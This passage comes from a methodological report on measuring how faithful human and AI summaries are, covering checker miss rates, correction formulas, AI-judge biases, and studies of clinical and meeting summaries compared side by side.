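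The high kappa did not reveal this because kappa measures only whether checkers mark the same sentences. If three people all overlook the same pronoun, they still agree perfectly. The good agreement in studies of medical quotations therefore doesn't prove that their checkers found most of the errors.

The choice of checkers made an even larger difference. In a first trial with one label per summary, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated 97% of the summaries faithful, while freelancers from Upwork, another hiring site, rated 64% faithful. The researchers themselves rated about half faithful (45% in the text of their paper, 55% in a table). An evaluator who had cheap online workers check the AI's summaries and specialists check the human ones could find a large gap between two equally faithful sets.

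Fiction leaves much unsaid, so checkers probably miss more errors in summaries of stories than in summaries of planning reports. These miss rates should not be applied to other kinds of text.

### One label for a whole summary

In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou tested whether people who give one label to a whole summary apply the one-error rule. They used four benchmarks that had whole-summary labels but no human labels for individual sentences, so five small open-weight language models labeled the sentences.

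Zhang and colleagues then combined each summary's sentence labels in two ways. They took the minimum, which follows the one-error rule: it is 0 if any sentence is unfaithful and 1 otherwise. They also took the mean, which is the share of faithful sentences. A three-sentence summary with one unfaithful sentence has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. If people applied the one-error rule, their labels for whole summaries should follow the minimum more closely than the mean.

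On the HaluEval and AggreFact-Other benchmarks, the human labels correlated better with the mean than with the minimum for all five models that labeled the sentences. On the other two, AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, the mean did better for three of the five. With the largest model, the correlations on HaluEval were 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum, but on DiverSumm they were 0.41 and 0.40.

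The pattern could also come from mistakes by the models that flag errors. If a model wrongly flags one sentence, the minimum drops to 0 while the mean barely moves. Zhang and colleagues calculated how often a model would have to be wrong to produce the pattern this way. An annotator then labeled 492 sentences without seeing the models' answers. The models disagreed with the annotator on between 10% and 29% of sentences, depending on the model and benchmark, which was always below the calculated error rate.

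They also looked for actual errors. They called a summary suspicious if its human label was "faithful" but all five models had flagged at least one sentence. For up to 25 of these summaries per benchmark, an annotator checked the sentences that all five had flagged.

| Benchmark | Suspicious share of "faithful" summaries | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
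| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

On AggreFact-Other, this implies that roughly three in ten "faithful" summaries contain a real error. But the samples are small, and the annotator knew that models had flagged every sentence, which may have encouraged the annotator to agree with them. HaluEval is also weaker evidence than it looks, because its "faithful" summaries seem to be reference texts from a news dataset that were assumed to be faithful without people judging each one.

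We can't tell from these results whether people forgave an error or never noticed it. Either way, giving each summary a single label could bias a comparison. One bad sentence in ten spoils the overall impression less than one in four, so whichever side writes longer summaries would benefit. Having checkers mark each sentence avoids most of this bias. Very long sentences may need to be split into claims, because Zhang and colleagues found the same averaging within sentences on two further datasets.

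### Professionals reviewing marks

Even professionals who mark individual errors miss many of them. For *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) at Google asked professional translators to review error marks on news translations and delete, change or add marks. The original marks came from the reviewer, a colleague or an AI system, and the reviewers did not know which. Each cell of the table shows the Chinese–English figure first, then the English–German one. Both columns are percentages of the original number of marks.

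| Whose marks | Deleted | Added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reviewer's own | 10.9% / 10.2% | 30.1% / 41.0% |
| A colleague's | 25.3% / 20.9% | 59.2% / 54.6% |
| An AI system's | 28.7% / 24.9% | 173.8% / 202.1% |

If the reviewers were right when they revised their own marks, their first pass found only about 75% of the errors in Chinese–English and 69% in English–German. Most of the WMT error rates for human translations come from a single pass, so professional translators probably make more errors than those rates show.

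Separate checkers agreed more often about which of two translations was better after both had reviewed existing marks. Agreement rose from about 57% to 65% for English–German and from about 53% to 57% for Chinese–English. People who have to look again may feel obliged to find something, but arbitrary new marks would have made different checkers agree less.

Riley and colleagues also tested whether reviewers trust existing marks too much. In one document per language pair, they planted false marks, each labeling as a major error a random word or two that none of the three original checkers had marked. Reviewers kept 12.8% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German. A few reviewers accounted for much of this. The median reviewer kept 9% and 14% respectively, while one English–German reviewer kept 79%. An evaluator could use planted marks to identify such reviewers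 before the real checking starts.

Checkers also treat the same error differently from one text to the next. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, looked at errors shared by two translations of the same passage. Checkers who saw one translation at a time marked the shared error consistently in only 27% of cases for Chinese–English and 45% for English–German. When they saw the two translations side by side, they did so in 68% and 79% of cases. Two summaries share less wording than two translations, but a clerk and an AI system can misread the same paragraph in the same way, and a checker should not penalize only one of them.

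### Some errors are easier to catch

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes the results of a randomized trial in a children's emergency department, which its researchers posted on the preprint site medRxiv. The analysis covered 117 children, and for 58 of them an AI model had drafted the documents for a doctor to correct. Doctors removed 18 of the 22 unsupported additions in the drafts but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly.

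So the doctors were good at spotting additions but bad at spotting abbreviations. With 22 cases of each, the true catch rates could be from about 60% to 95% for additions and from 11% to 50% for abbreviations. None of the discrepancies left in the doctors' final records was rated seriously consequential. The doctors were doing their normal work, and a researcher paid to look for errors would probably catch more.

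Experience may matter too. In a smaller test, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one AI draft described a splint that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians deleted it, and the least experienced one left it in.

Even checkers with no prejudice can bias a comparison if they catch some types of error more often than others and the AI and the people make those types in different proportions. Suppose they catch 82% of additions and 27% of distortions, as in the trial. If 80% of the AI's errors are additions and the rest distortions, and the people's errors are the reverse, checkers will catch 71% of the AI's errors but 38% of the people's.

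The bias could equally run the other way. AI systems write fluently, so their errors may be harder to notice than a person's. The freelancers' labels in *STORYSUMM* fit this idea. Subbiah and colleagues called an unfaithful summary hard to detect if one of the three freelancers had missed the error. By that definition, 6 of the 15 unfaithful summaries by the older models were hard to detect, compared with 15 of the 20 by the newer ones, though the two groups had summarized different stories. Nobody seems to have measured how well the same checkers find human and AI errors in summaries.

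### How missed errors change the result

Suppose people and an AI system each write 10,000 sentences and make errors in exactly 5% of them. Checkers catch half of the AI's errors and 70% of the people's, and they wrongly flag 1% of the correct sentences in each set.

| | AI | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences with an error | 500 | 500 |
| Errors caught | 250 | 350 |
| Correct sentences wrongly flagged | 95 | 95 |
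| Flagged sentences in total | 345 | 445 |
| Observed error rate | 3.45% | 4.45% |

The people seem to make 29% more errors than the AI, and the difference is statistically significant, although the true rates are the same. Collecting more summaries would only make the evaluator more confident in this false result.

An evaluator who knows how well the checkers perform can correct for this. Let *e* be the true error rate, *c* the share of errors that checkers catch, and *f* the share of correct sentences that they wrongly flag. The observed rate *o* is then

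*o* = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

and solving for *e* gives

*e* = (*o* − *f*) ÷ (*c* − *f*)

This is (0.0345 − 0.01) ÷ (0.50 − 0.01) = 0.05 for the AI and (0.0445 − 0.01) ÷ (0.70 − 0.01) = 0.05 for the people. Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

If checkers treat both sides equally, then by the same formula the gap between the observed rates is the true gap multiplied by *c* − *f*. For example, if checkers catch 60% of errors on both sides and wrongly flag 1% of correct sentences, true rates of 5% and 10% appear as 3.95% and 6.9%. The better side still looks better, but the gap shrinks from 5 points to about 3, so the study needs more summaries to detect it.

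The correction depends on accurate values of *c* and *f*. When errors are rare, *f* matters a great deal because checkers have so many correct sentences to flag by mistake. In the example, the AI's corrected rate is 5% if checkers wrongly flag 1% of correct sentences, but it would be 3% if they flagged 2% and almost 7% if they flagged none. A wrong value of *c* changes the result less. Catch rates of 40% and 60% give corrected rates of 6.3% and 4.2%.

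An evaluator can estimate the catch rate by planting errors in summaries and counting how many the checkers find. About 90 planted errors per side are enough to estimate a catch rate near 60% to within 10 percentage points. Estimating a false-alarm rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 sentences known to be correct. Planted errors should imitate real ones, since checkers will find a clumsy insertion more easily than a natural slip.

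A second method uses two groups of checkers who work independently, and it needs no planted errors. One group's catch rate can be estimated as the share of the other group's finds that it also found. In *STORYSUMM*, the freelancers caught 24, or 56%, of the 43 unfaithful summaries that the researchers found. The freelancers found 35 in all, so the estimated total is 35 ÷ 0.56, or about 63. This is close to the 60 that Subbiah and colleagues had after the third round of checking. The method tends to underestimate the total because both groups find the easy errors and miss the hard ones.

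### AI checkers

An AI checker can go through thousands of sentences cheaply and without tiring. Researchers usually judge its accuracy by how often it agrees with human labels, which is a problem when those labels are unreliable.

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check the summaries in two older benchmarks, QAGS-C and SummEval. The models agreed with the human labels in 86% to 89% of cases. Two of the researchers then reviewed cases where the two models and the human label disagreed. Where both models had contradicted the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases on QAGS-C and 55 of 63 on SummEval. This suggests that some of the models' apparent mistakes were mistakes in the labels. But the reviewers could see the models' reasons, which can persuade people too easily, as the 15 false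 alarms in *STORYSUMM* show.

High percentage agreement may also mean very little. On SummEval, 18.4% of the summaries are labeled "unfaithful", so a checker that approved everything would agree with the labels almost 82% of the time. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) compared an AI judge's faithfulness labels with the researchers' own on 105 responses by recent models. The judge called every response faithful, so it agreed with the researchers on 102 and missed all three inaccuracies they had found. Its agreement was 97%, but its kappa was 0. An evaluator should therefore report an AI checker's catch rate and false-alarm rate separately.

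Newer models do well on some related tasks. According to *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and human annotators gave the same grade to between 90% and 93% of answers to factual questions, with kappas between 0.82 and 0.88. But grading a short answer is easier than checking a summary against a long source, so these figures may not apply to checking summaries.

Human checkers do not agree perfectly with each other either, so the level of agreement between them is a more realistic standard for an AI checker. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, took translations that several groups of people had marked, treated one group's marks as the truth, and ranked the other groups alongside automatic scoring software. The software often did as well as the people or better. On English–Spanish translations from 2024, for example,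 the best program ranked pairs of translation systems with 86% accuracy, compared with 80% for the human group.

Proietti and colleagues do not conclude that software now checks translations as well as people do. Some of the human marking was poor. One program that judged only fluency, without considering the meaning of the source, did as well as a human group, so the translations may have differed mainly in style. A program can also score well by imitating the habits of the people whose marks are treated as correct. And it can rank translations correctly without finding the individual errors in them, which is a problem for an evaluator who wants to count errors.

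AI checkers also tend to favor text by the same model. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models each ranked eight answers to medical questions, including their own. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did, and all eight showed this bias to some degree. The quality of the answers did not explain it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias remains when models score against fixed criteria, and that it grew with text length on two of its benchmarks.

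AI judges may also favor text by models similar to themselves. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes earlier studies in which they preferred text by models from the same family or by models that behave like them. In a comparison with people, this would favor the AI, since no human writer belongs to the judge's model family.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that AI judges change their verdicts when a text is labeled as their own or as another model's, so hiding the author's name helps. But it isn't enough, because the eight medical judges favored their own answers even when nobody told them which were theirs. An evaluator should choose a checker from a different model family than the AI that wrote the summaries, and measure the share of errors it catches separately for human and AI summaries.

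### A protocol for checking

The council that wants to compare its clerks with an AI tool could organize the checking like this:

1. Candidates for the job mark a few summaries with known errors and review a few sets of marks that include false ones. The council turns away anyone who misses most of the errors or accepts most of the false marks.
2. Someone who will not do any checking plants realistic errors in spare summaries, about 90 in the clerks' and 90 in the AI's, with the same mixture of types. These summaries go into the pile with the others but do not count toward the result.
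3. For each report, a checker first lists what the reader needs to know, so that omissions can be marked too. The same checker then goes through the clerk's summary and the AI's sentence by sentence, without knowing who wrote which, and notes the type and severity of each error and the passage in the report that it contradicts.
4. A second checker reviews the marks, deletes wrong ones and adds missing ones. A few planted false marks show whether this person is really reviewing them. Suggestions from an AI checker can go in at this stage, with nothing to show where they came from.
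5. A third person settles the disagreements without knowing who wrote the summary or who made the mark. This person should also get some sentences that nobody flagged, since otherwise the mere fact that a sentence has arrived for review suggests that something is wrong with it.
6. The council calculates catch and false-alarm rates for the clerks' summaries and the AI's separately, and publishes the observed error rates next to the corrected ones.

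Two passes over the 938 summaries of 469 reports, at ten minutes per summary, would take over 300 hours. The council could save much of that time by using the full procedure on only a random sample of about 100 reports and giving the rest a single pass. It would then use the first pass's catch and false-alarm rates, measured on the sample and the planted errors, to correct the error rates for the other reports.

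## What side-by-side tests of people and AI have found

Several research teams have had people and AI systems summarize the same material, then compared the summaries' errors or ratings. People's summaries were more faithful in most of these tests, though by widely varying margins, and the AI did better in a few. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, and nearly all of it concerns models that their developers have since replaced.

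### Hospital discharge summaries

When a patient leaves the hospital, a physician writes a discharge summary for whoever takes over the care. Williams, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, tested whether GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, could write these as well as physicians. They randomly selected 100 stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco, between 2019 and 2022. The model wrote an account of each stay from its clinical notes. They compared this with the account the hospital's physicians had written at the time, almost certainly without AI, since ChatGPT only came out at the end of 2022.

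Two physicians reviewed each hospital stay, from a group of fourteen, without knowing which summary came from the model. They checked both summaries for errors by comparing them with the clinical notes rather than with each other. A researcher then merged their two lists of errors so that each error counted once. The physicians also rated the potential harm of each error, and of each summary as a whole, on a scale from 0 to 7.

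| | AI | Physicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omissions per summary | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Distortions per summary | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Unsupported additions per summary | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Average harm per error | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Average harm per whole summary | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Errors with a harm score of 4 or more, all 100 summaries | 6 | 5 |

The model made 60% more errors than the physicians, and omissions account for about four-fifths of the difference. Without omissions, the model averaged 1.16 errors per summary and the physicians 0.96. The physicians made slightly more unsupported additions, but that difference could easily be chance. Reviewers rated the model's summaries as more concise and less comprehensive, so asking it for more detail might have narrowed the gap.

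Reviewers rated the model's summaries as more than twice as harmful on average as the physicians', although the average error was equally harmful in both. These findings can both be true because the average harm per error doesn't depend on the number of errors. A writer who makes one mistake with a harm score of 1 has the same average as a writer who makes ten such mistakes.

If harm added up, each AI summary would carry 2.91 × 1.35 = 3.9 points of harm and each physician's summary 1.82 × 1.34 = 2.4, a difference of about 60%. The reviewers saw a larger difference, possibly because omissions can make each other worse. A doctor who reads about a new diagnosis may notice that the summary doesn't mention a drug for it, but if the diagnosis is missing too, nothing prompts the doctor to ask about a drug.

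The score for the whole summary is more useful to a hospital than the average score per error, because the next doctor receives the whole summary. But neither average is a good measure of dangerous mistakes. Only 11 errors in total scored a 4, which means potential for permanent harm, so the model's true rate of such errors could be anywhere from a third of the physicians' rate to five times as high. Ten of the 11 were omissions.

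### What the physicians knew

The figures for unsupported additions are harder to interpret than the others. The physicians had treated patients on the ward, while the model had only the notes, and Williams and colleagues had removed the notes about the discharge itself. If a physician mentioned something the patient said on the last morning, it might have been true, but reviewers would have found no support for it and marked it as an addition.

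As with the BBC journalists' opening sentences in XSum, some of the unsupported statements counted in the physicians' rate of 0.31 are therefore probably true, but nobody knows how many. The result doesn't show that physicians invent things as often as GPT-4 Turbo did. To find out, researchers would have to ask the physicians where each unsupported statement came from, preferably within days of the discharge.

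Three other features limit the result. The reviewers may have recognized some of the physicians' summaries, which contained more abbreviations and blanked-out names. The sample excluded stays longer than six days and those with more than 31,000 tokens of notes (roughly 23,000 words), which are probably harder to summarize. Although the model made many more errors, reviewers showed no significant preference and rated overall quality about the same (3.67 out of 5 for the model and 3.77 for the physicians), so asking only for preferences would have missed the difference in errors.

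### Two hospital tests with weaker checks

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) reported a closer result at a Dutch hospital. The study used 292 summaries that physicians had written for patients discharged during one week of April 2025. A GPT-4o tool in the hospital's record system wrote a second version of each. Two clinicians rated each pair without knowing who had written which, giving up to 5 points each for completeness, correctness and conciseness. The median total was 14 out of 15 for both the physicians' summaries and the AI's.

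The totals were equal because the AI gained in conciseness what it lost in completeness. Its summaries averaged 124 words, and the physicians' averaged 204. The difference was clearer on a more practical question, whether the clinician would trust the summary in routine care. Both raters trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries but only 85.3% of the AI's. They both rejected nine of the AI's summaries and none of the physicians'.

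Correctness scores for the two versions did not differ significantly, but the raters could not see the patients' records. They could notice a medically implausible statement, or one that contradicted the other version, but not a believable invention. Mehri and colleagues report that the raters identified no hallucinations, which is weak evidence that there were none. Without the records, the study measured how good the summaries looked to a reader, not how faithful they were. The researchers defend the design by noting, correctly, that doctors often read discharge summaries without the full record.

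AI most clearly outperformed people in a test at a newborn intensive care unit in India. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* (Singh, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries of 401 stays with the full patient records.

| Errors in all 401 summaries | AI | Clinicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omissions | 1,010 | 2,703 |
| Unsupported additions | 31 | 54 |
| Contradictions of the record | 43 | 112 |

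The same small OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, wrote the AI summaries and checked all of them. AI checkers tend to favor text written by the same model, and the researchers had also revised the model's instructions 15 times to reduce the omissions that the checker reported. The clinicians had written their summaries as part of their ordinary work, without trying to satisfy the checklist.

More than a third of the clinicians' errors concerned vital signs, mostly omitted details such as blood pressure. The checker counted a missing detail as an omission if it was on the checklist and in the record, whether or not that baby's next doctor needed it. The paper also reports incompatible scores for avoiding unsupported content. In one place the AI scores 0.95 and the clinicians 0.78, but in another the AI scores 0.692 and the clinicians 0.738. AI may well omit less than busy clinicians when it has to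 fill in a fixed template, but this study can't establish by how much.

### Notes from recorded consultations

Researchers can avoid the problem of private knowledge by having the AI and the people work from the same recording. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, did this with 97 outpatient visits from October 2024. For each visit, Suki, a commercial AI scribe, wrote one note, and specialists who had not taken part wrote another from the same recording and transcript as a matched baseline. Two blinded reviewers per visit, who also had the recording, found unsupported additions in 31% of the AI's notes and 20% of the specialists'.

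The published p-value for this difference is 0.01, meaning that a gap at least this large would have a 1% chance of occurring if the true rates were equal. A test gives about the same value if it counts the two reviewers' verdicts on each note as separate notes, which doubles the sample to 194 per side. With 97 notes per side, an ordinary test of the same percentages gives about 0.08, so the evidence for a real difference is weaker than the published value suggests. The human rate also depends on only five people, because a single specialist wrote all the notes in each field. The study's five researchers were all affiliated with Suki, though the result was unfavorable to its product.

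The reviewers preferred the AI's note in 47% of cases and the specialist's in 39%, despite the additions. They rated the AI's notes as more thorough but less accurate and less succinct. In the first two discharge studies, by contrast, the AI was briefer and less complete than the physicians. None of these teams gave both sides the same length limit, so some of the differences in omissions and additions may reflect how much each side wrote.

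The US Veterans Health Administration found a much larger gap. For a study published in April 2026, Reddy and colleagues recorded five simulated primary care visits and had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from the recordings. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that 30 blinded raters scored the notes on ten qualities and that the human notes scored higher in all five cases. The AI scribes did worst on a back pain case, where their notes averaged 20.3 out of 50 and the clinicians' averaged 43.8, according to The Hospitalist. The gap was also wider when the recording contained background noise or the speakers wore masks.

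These scores combine faithfulness with other qualities. The AI notes did worse on accuracy and freedom from hallucination, but the gaps were especially large for thoroughness, organization and usefulness. The researchers' contracts prevented them from interpreting individual vendors' results, so readers can't tell whether a few poor products pulled the average down or how old the underlying models were.

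AI scored higher than clinicians in a smaller test that used a version of the same rating scale. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 18 AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40, while the clinicians' notes on the same appointments averaged 34.6. The AI notes scored much higher on thoroughness and organization but slightly lower on accuracy, at 4.67 out of 5 against the clinicians' 4.83.

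AI scores varied much more than human scores across these three tests. Converted to points out of 5, the human notes scored between 4.2 and 4.4 in all three, while the AI notes scored 4.2 in the Suki test, 4.6 in the small outpatient test and 2.0 in the veterans' back pain case. Raters in different studies may use a scale differently, but differences in the products and recordings probably explain much of the spread. Palm and colleagues excluded recordings too poor to transcribe, while the veterans' study deliberately included difficult audio. A hospital with noisy consulting rooms should therefore test an AI scribe on its own recordings.

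Some hospitals employ professional scribes, who might be a better baseline than clinicians for judging AI-written notes. Morey and colleagues compared an AI scribe with human scribes across 710 emergency visits. According to the review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, the AI's notes were similar in quality to the human scribes' notes for adults but worse for children.

Results can also depend on what a summary has to cover. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* describes a test in which summaries had to capture patients' values and circumstances as well as their medical problems. When checked against the transcripts, the human summaries were more correct than the AI ones.

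### Meetings and research literature

Outside medicine, the comparisons are fewer and less strict. For *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025), the journalist Hilke Schellmann and a team of researchers summarized local government meetings in three American communities. They then had ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Perplexity Pro summarize the same meetings, running each of six prompts five times.

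For summaries of about 200 words, every chatbot except Gemini did better than the people. The AI summaries contained more facts and almost no hallucinations. For summaries of about 500 words, the people did better. The AI summaries of that length had more hallucinations than the short AI summaries and contained only about half of the facts in the human versions.

The team used the human summary as the list of facts to look for, so the human summary was guaranteed to score 100%. An AI summary that chose other, equally important facts would get no credit for them, so the AI's 50% does not show that it left out half of what mattered. Two people summarizing a three-hour meeting would also choose different facts, and the AI's score is hard to judge without knowing how much their summaries would overlap. A second human summary of each meeting would have provided that comparison.

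The human summaries took three to four hours each, while the chatbots needed about a minute. The human baseline is therefore closer to careful expert work than to what a reporter could normally do before a deadline. The article doesn't mention hiding the summaries' authorship from the judges.

A small change in wording can make a science summary overgeneralize, turning a finding about some patients into a claim about all of them. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports that Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared AI summaries of abstracts and full articles with the original texts and with digests by experts. It lists overgeneralization among the faults that can make readers misinterpret or mistrust AI-written accounts of research. The expert digests are important because people overgeneralize too, as the studies of press releases showed.

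*Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026) compared specialists with three AI models at answering clinical questions by summarizing published research. Ten specialists each wrote one answer of 200 to 300 words, and the models answered the same questions using abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research. The specialists then rated each other's answers and the AI's without knowing who had written them, starting from 10 and subtracting one point for each flaw.

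| Writer | Correctness | Completeness | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialists | 9.14 | 8.86 | 8.14 |
| Sonnet (Anthropic) | 9.12 | 8.40 | 7.34 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 8.16 | 8.26 | 6.60 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 8.56 | 7.86 | 6.12 |

The specialists and Sonnet scored almost the same on correctness. The specialists misinterpreted the literature least, while Sonnet had the fewest deductions for fabricated content and none for fabricated citations. The other differences between them were not statistically significant, but the study had only ten questions and could have missed a modest difference.

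The test measured how well writers found studies as well as how faithfully they reported them, because the writers did not start from the same articles. An answer could lose points for missing an important study even if it reported every study it cited correctly. The blinding was also incomplete. Raters identified the human answer in 32 of 50 attempts, compared with about 12 or 13 expected from guessing among four answers. They ranked the human answer first 26 times, which may be partly because they recognized it.

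### Models from 2026

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of recent models. It compares human summaries with those by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The human summaries came from five existing datasets, whose sources range from Chinese web novels to European Union laws in 24 languages. For 1,820 of the sources, three online workers each rated the human summary and all five AI summaries from 1 to 5. The workers had passed a qualification test that most applicants failed, and did not know that any of the summaries came from a person.

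Raters scored the human summaries higher for faithfulness and for how much important information they contained, with leads of 0.17 to 0.51 points over individual models. GPT-5.4 and Claude scored higher than people for coherence, so good style does not explain the human lead.

Because the models may have seen the existing summaries in training, Liu and colleagues also had 81 online workers write 120 new ones, following the same instructions as the models. The writers had two hours for each and were told not to use AI. The human lead in faithfulness over the average of the five models grew slightly in all five datasets, to between 0.32 and 0.45 points. If some writers secretly used AI, the real lead was probably larger. But the writers could consult Wikipedia and books to understand the source, while the models had only the source.

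The models did slightly better with improved instructions. People's win rate for faithfulness against the average model fell from 68% to 65% when the models had to list the most important claims and the evidence for them before writing, and to 64% when the models checked and revised their own drafts. Both figures come from a subset of 120 sources, so such small changes could be due to chance.

The five models also judged the summaries and preferred the human ones, even though AI judges usually favor AI text. Liu and colleagues had excluded each model's ratings of its own work, and including them reduced the human lead in faithfulness over Claude from 0.49 to 0.26 points. On research papers rewritten as science news, the human lead in the AI judges' ratings grew with the length of the paper, from 0.26 points for the shortest third to 0.57 for the longest third.

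Ratings from 1 to 5 do not show how many errors a summary contains, and a worker comparing six summaries may not check every sentence against a long source. Liu and colleagues also tested the summaries with four programs, all running on GPT-5.4, that split each summary into claims and look for support. The table gives the programs' average scores when they could use only the source. These scores are roughly the share of claims that the source supported.

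| Source | Human summaries | Average of the five models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese web novels | 84% | 78% |
| Research papers, rewritten as science news | 69% | 74% |
| Several news articles about one event | 82% | 75% |
| Recorded research talks | 80% | 73% |
| European Union laws | 85% | 79% |

Science news is the exception. Human writers scored lower there because journalists who explain a study to the public add background that isn't in the paper, and the programs counted it as unsupported. When the programs could also search the web, the human score rose to about the level of the other datasets, so much of the added material was probably true. It was still unfaithful in the strict sense, but the task's instructions had invited writers to explain technical terms. An evaluator who gives such an instruction should not count a correct explanation as an error.

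In the other rows, people lead AI by six or seven percentage points, but the scores are hard to believe. They would mean that about one claim in seven in the European Union's official summaries has no support in the law. The programs probably flag many correct claims as unsupported, which makes both people and AI look worse than they are and may distort the gap between them.

### Comparing the tests

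The table lists the main tests.

| Study | AI tested | Human writers | Blinding | Severity graded? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, 2024 | Hospital physicians, in routine work | Yes, with some clues left | Yes, by possible harm | People made fewer errors |
| Mehri and colleagues | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Hospital physicians, in routine work | Yes, but raters had no patient records | No | Equal correctness; people more complete |
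| Singh and colleagues | gpt-4o-mini, stays from 2024–25 | Intensive care clinicians, in routine work | AI checker scored each version separately | No | AI made fewer errors |
| Palm and colleagues | Suki, October 2024 | Five specialists, from recordings | Yes | No | People had fewer additions |
| Reddy and colleagues | 11 undisclosed scribes, published 2026 | 18 clinicians, from recordings | Yes | No | People scored higher in every case |
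| CJR | Four chatbots, 2025 | The research team | Not mentioned | No | AI mostly better at short summaries, people at long ones |
| Lozano and colleagues | Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, published 2026 | Ten headache specialists | Yes, but raters often recognized the human answer | No | People and Sonnet equal on correctness |
| Liu and colleagues | Five models, spring 2026 | Authors of existing summaries; 81 online workers | Yes | No | People rated more faithful |

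Only Williams's team graded how serious the errors were. The other studies can show whether people or AI made more errors or got better ratings, but not whose errors would do more damage.

Differences in method alone can change error rates greatly, as Fox and colleagues showed for AI scribes, so rates from different rows are not directly comparable. The first and fourth rows, for example, don't show whether Suki was more or less faithful than GPT-4 Turbo.

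None of these results shows whether people are still more faithful than the best current models, because the systems tested are no longer the latest. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, gpt-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 are all old models, even where the study came out in 2026. The chatbots in the meeting test have newer versions, and a year later Suki's researchers described their October 2024 notes as somewhat outdated. The more recent models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also have successors now.

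The human responses from a good test stay useful longer than the AI responses. A hospital with access to the 100 San Francisco stays could have a current model summarize the same notes, then mix its summaries with the physicians' and have new reviewers mark both. The reviewers would have to mark the physicians' summaries again because the published figure of 1.82 errors came from different reviewers, which would make it a borrowed baseline for the new model rather than a matched one.

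## Scoring the comparison and deciding what it shows

Suppose the council can only afford a small study of 100 planning reports. The AI summarizes all of them, and ten clerks summarize ten each. Checkers grade the errors on the four-level scale and get these invented counts:

| | Minor | Major | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 180 | 20 | 2 |
| Clerks | 120 | 30 | 1 |

The AI made more errors in total but fewer major ones. Neither side is better at every level, so the winner depends on the weights. With MQM's weights of 1, 5 and 25, the AI gets 180 + 100 + 50 = 330 penalty points and the clerks get 120 + 150 + 25 = 295, so the clerks win. If the council decides that a major error is ten times as bad as a minor one and keeps the other weights, the AI gets 430 points and the clerks get 445, so the AI wins.

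The council can work out where the result changes. Let a minor error cost 1 point, a major error *w* and a critical error *c*. The AI scores better when

180 + 20*w* + 2*c* < 120 + 30*w* + *c*

Collecting the terms gives 60 + *c* < 10*w*, or

*w* > 6 + *c*/10

The AI made ten fewer major errors than the humans, but 60 more minor errors and one more critical error. If a minor error counts for 1 penalty point and a critical error for 25, the AI scores better only if a major error counts for more than 8.5. If a critical error counts for 100, a major error must count for more than 16.

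MQM's weights rise by the same factor at each step, so *c* equals *w*². With any weights of this kind, the clerks lead by *w*² − 10*w* + 60 points. The lead is smallest when *w* is 5, at 35 points. So anyone who agrees with Lommel and colleagues that penalties should rise exponentially would prefer the clerks here, however steep the rise.

If the council publishes a single score, it should therefore also publish the counts at each severity level and the break-even formula, so that a councilor who disagrees with the weights can check whether different ones would change the result.

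### Reporting the difference

The clerks' lead of 35 points could easily be due to chance. If errors occur independently, a rough standard error can be calculated from the counts. Each severity level adds its number of errors times the square of its weight to the variance of the total, which gives 180 + 20 × 25 + 2 × 625 = 1,930 for the AI and 1,495 for the clerks. The standard error of the difference is √(1,930 + 1,495), or about 59 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from the clerks doing 80 points worse than the AI to 150 points better. Three critical errors account for more than half of the variance. If the AI had made one of these and the clerks two, the AI would have won by 15 points under MQM's weights.

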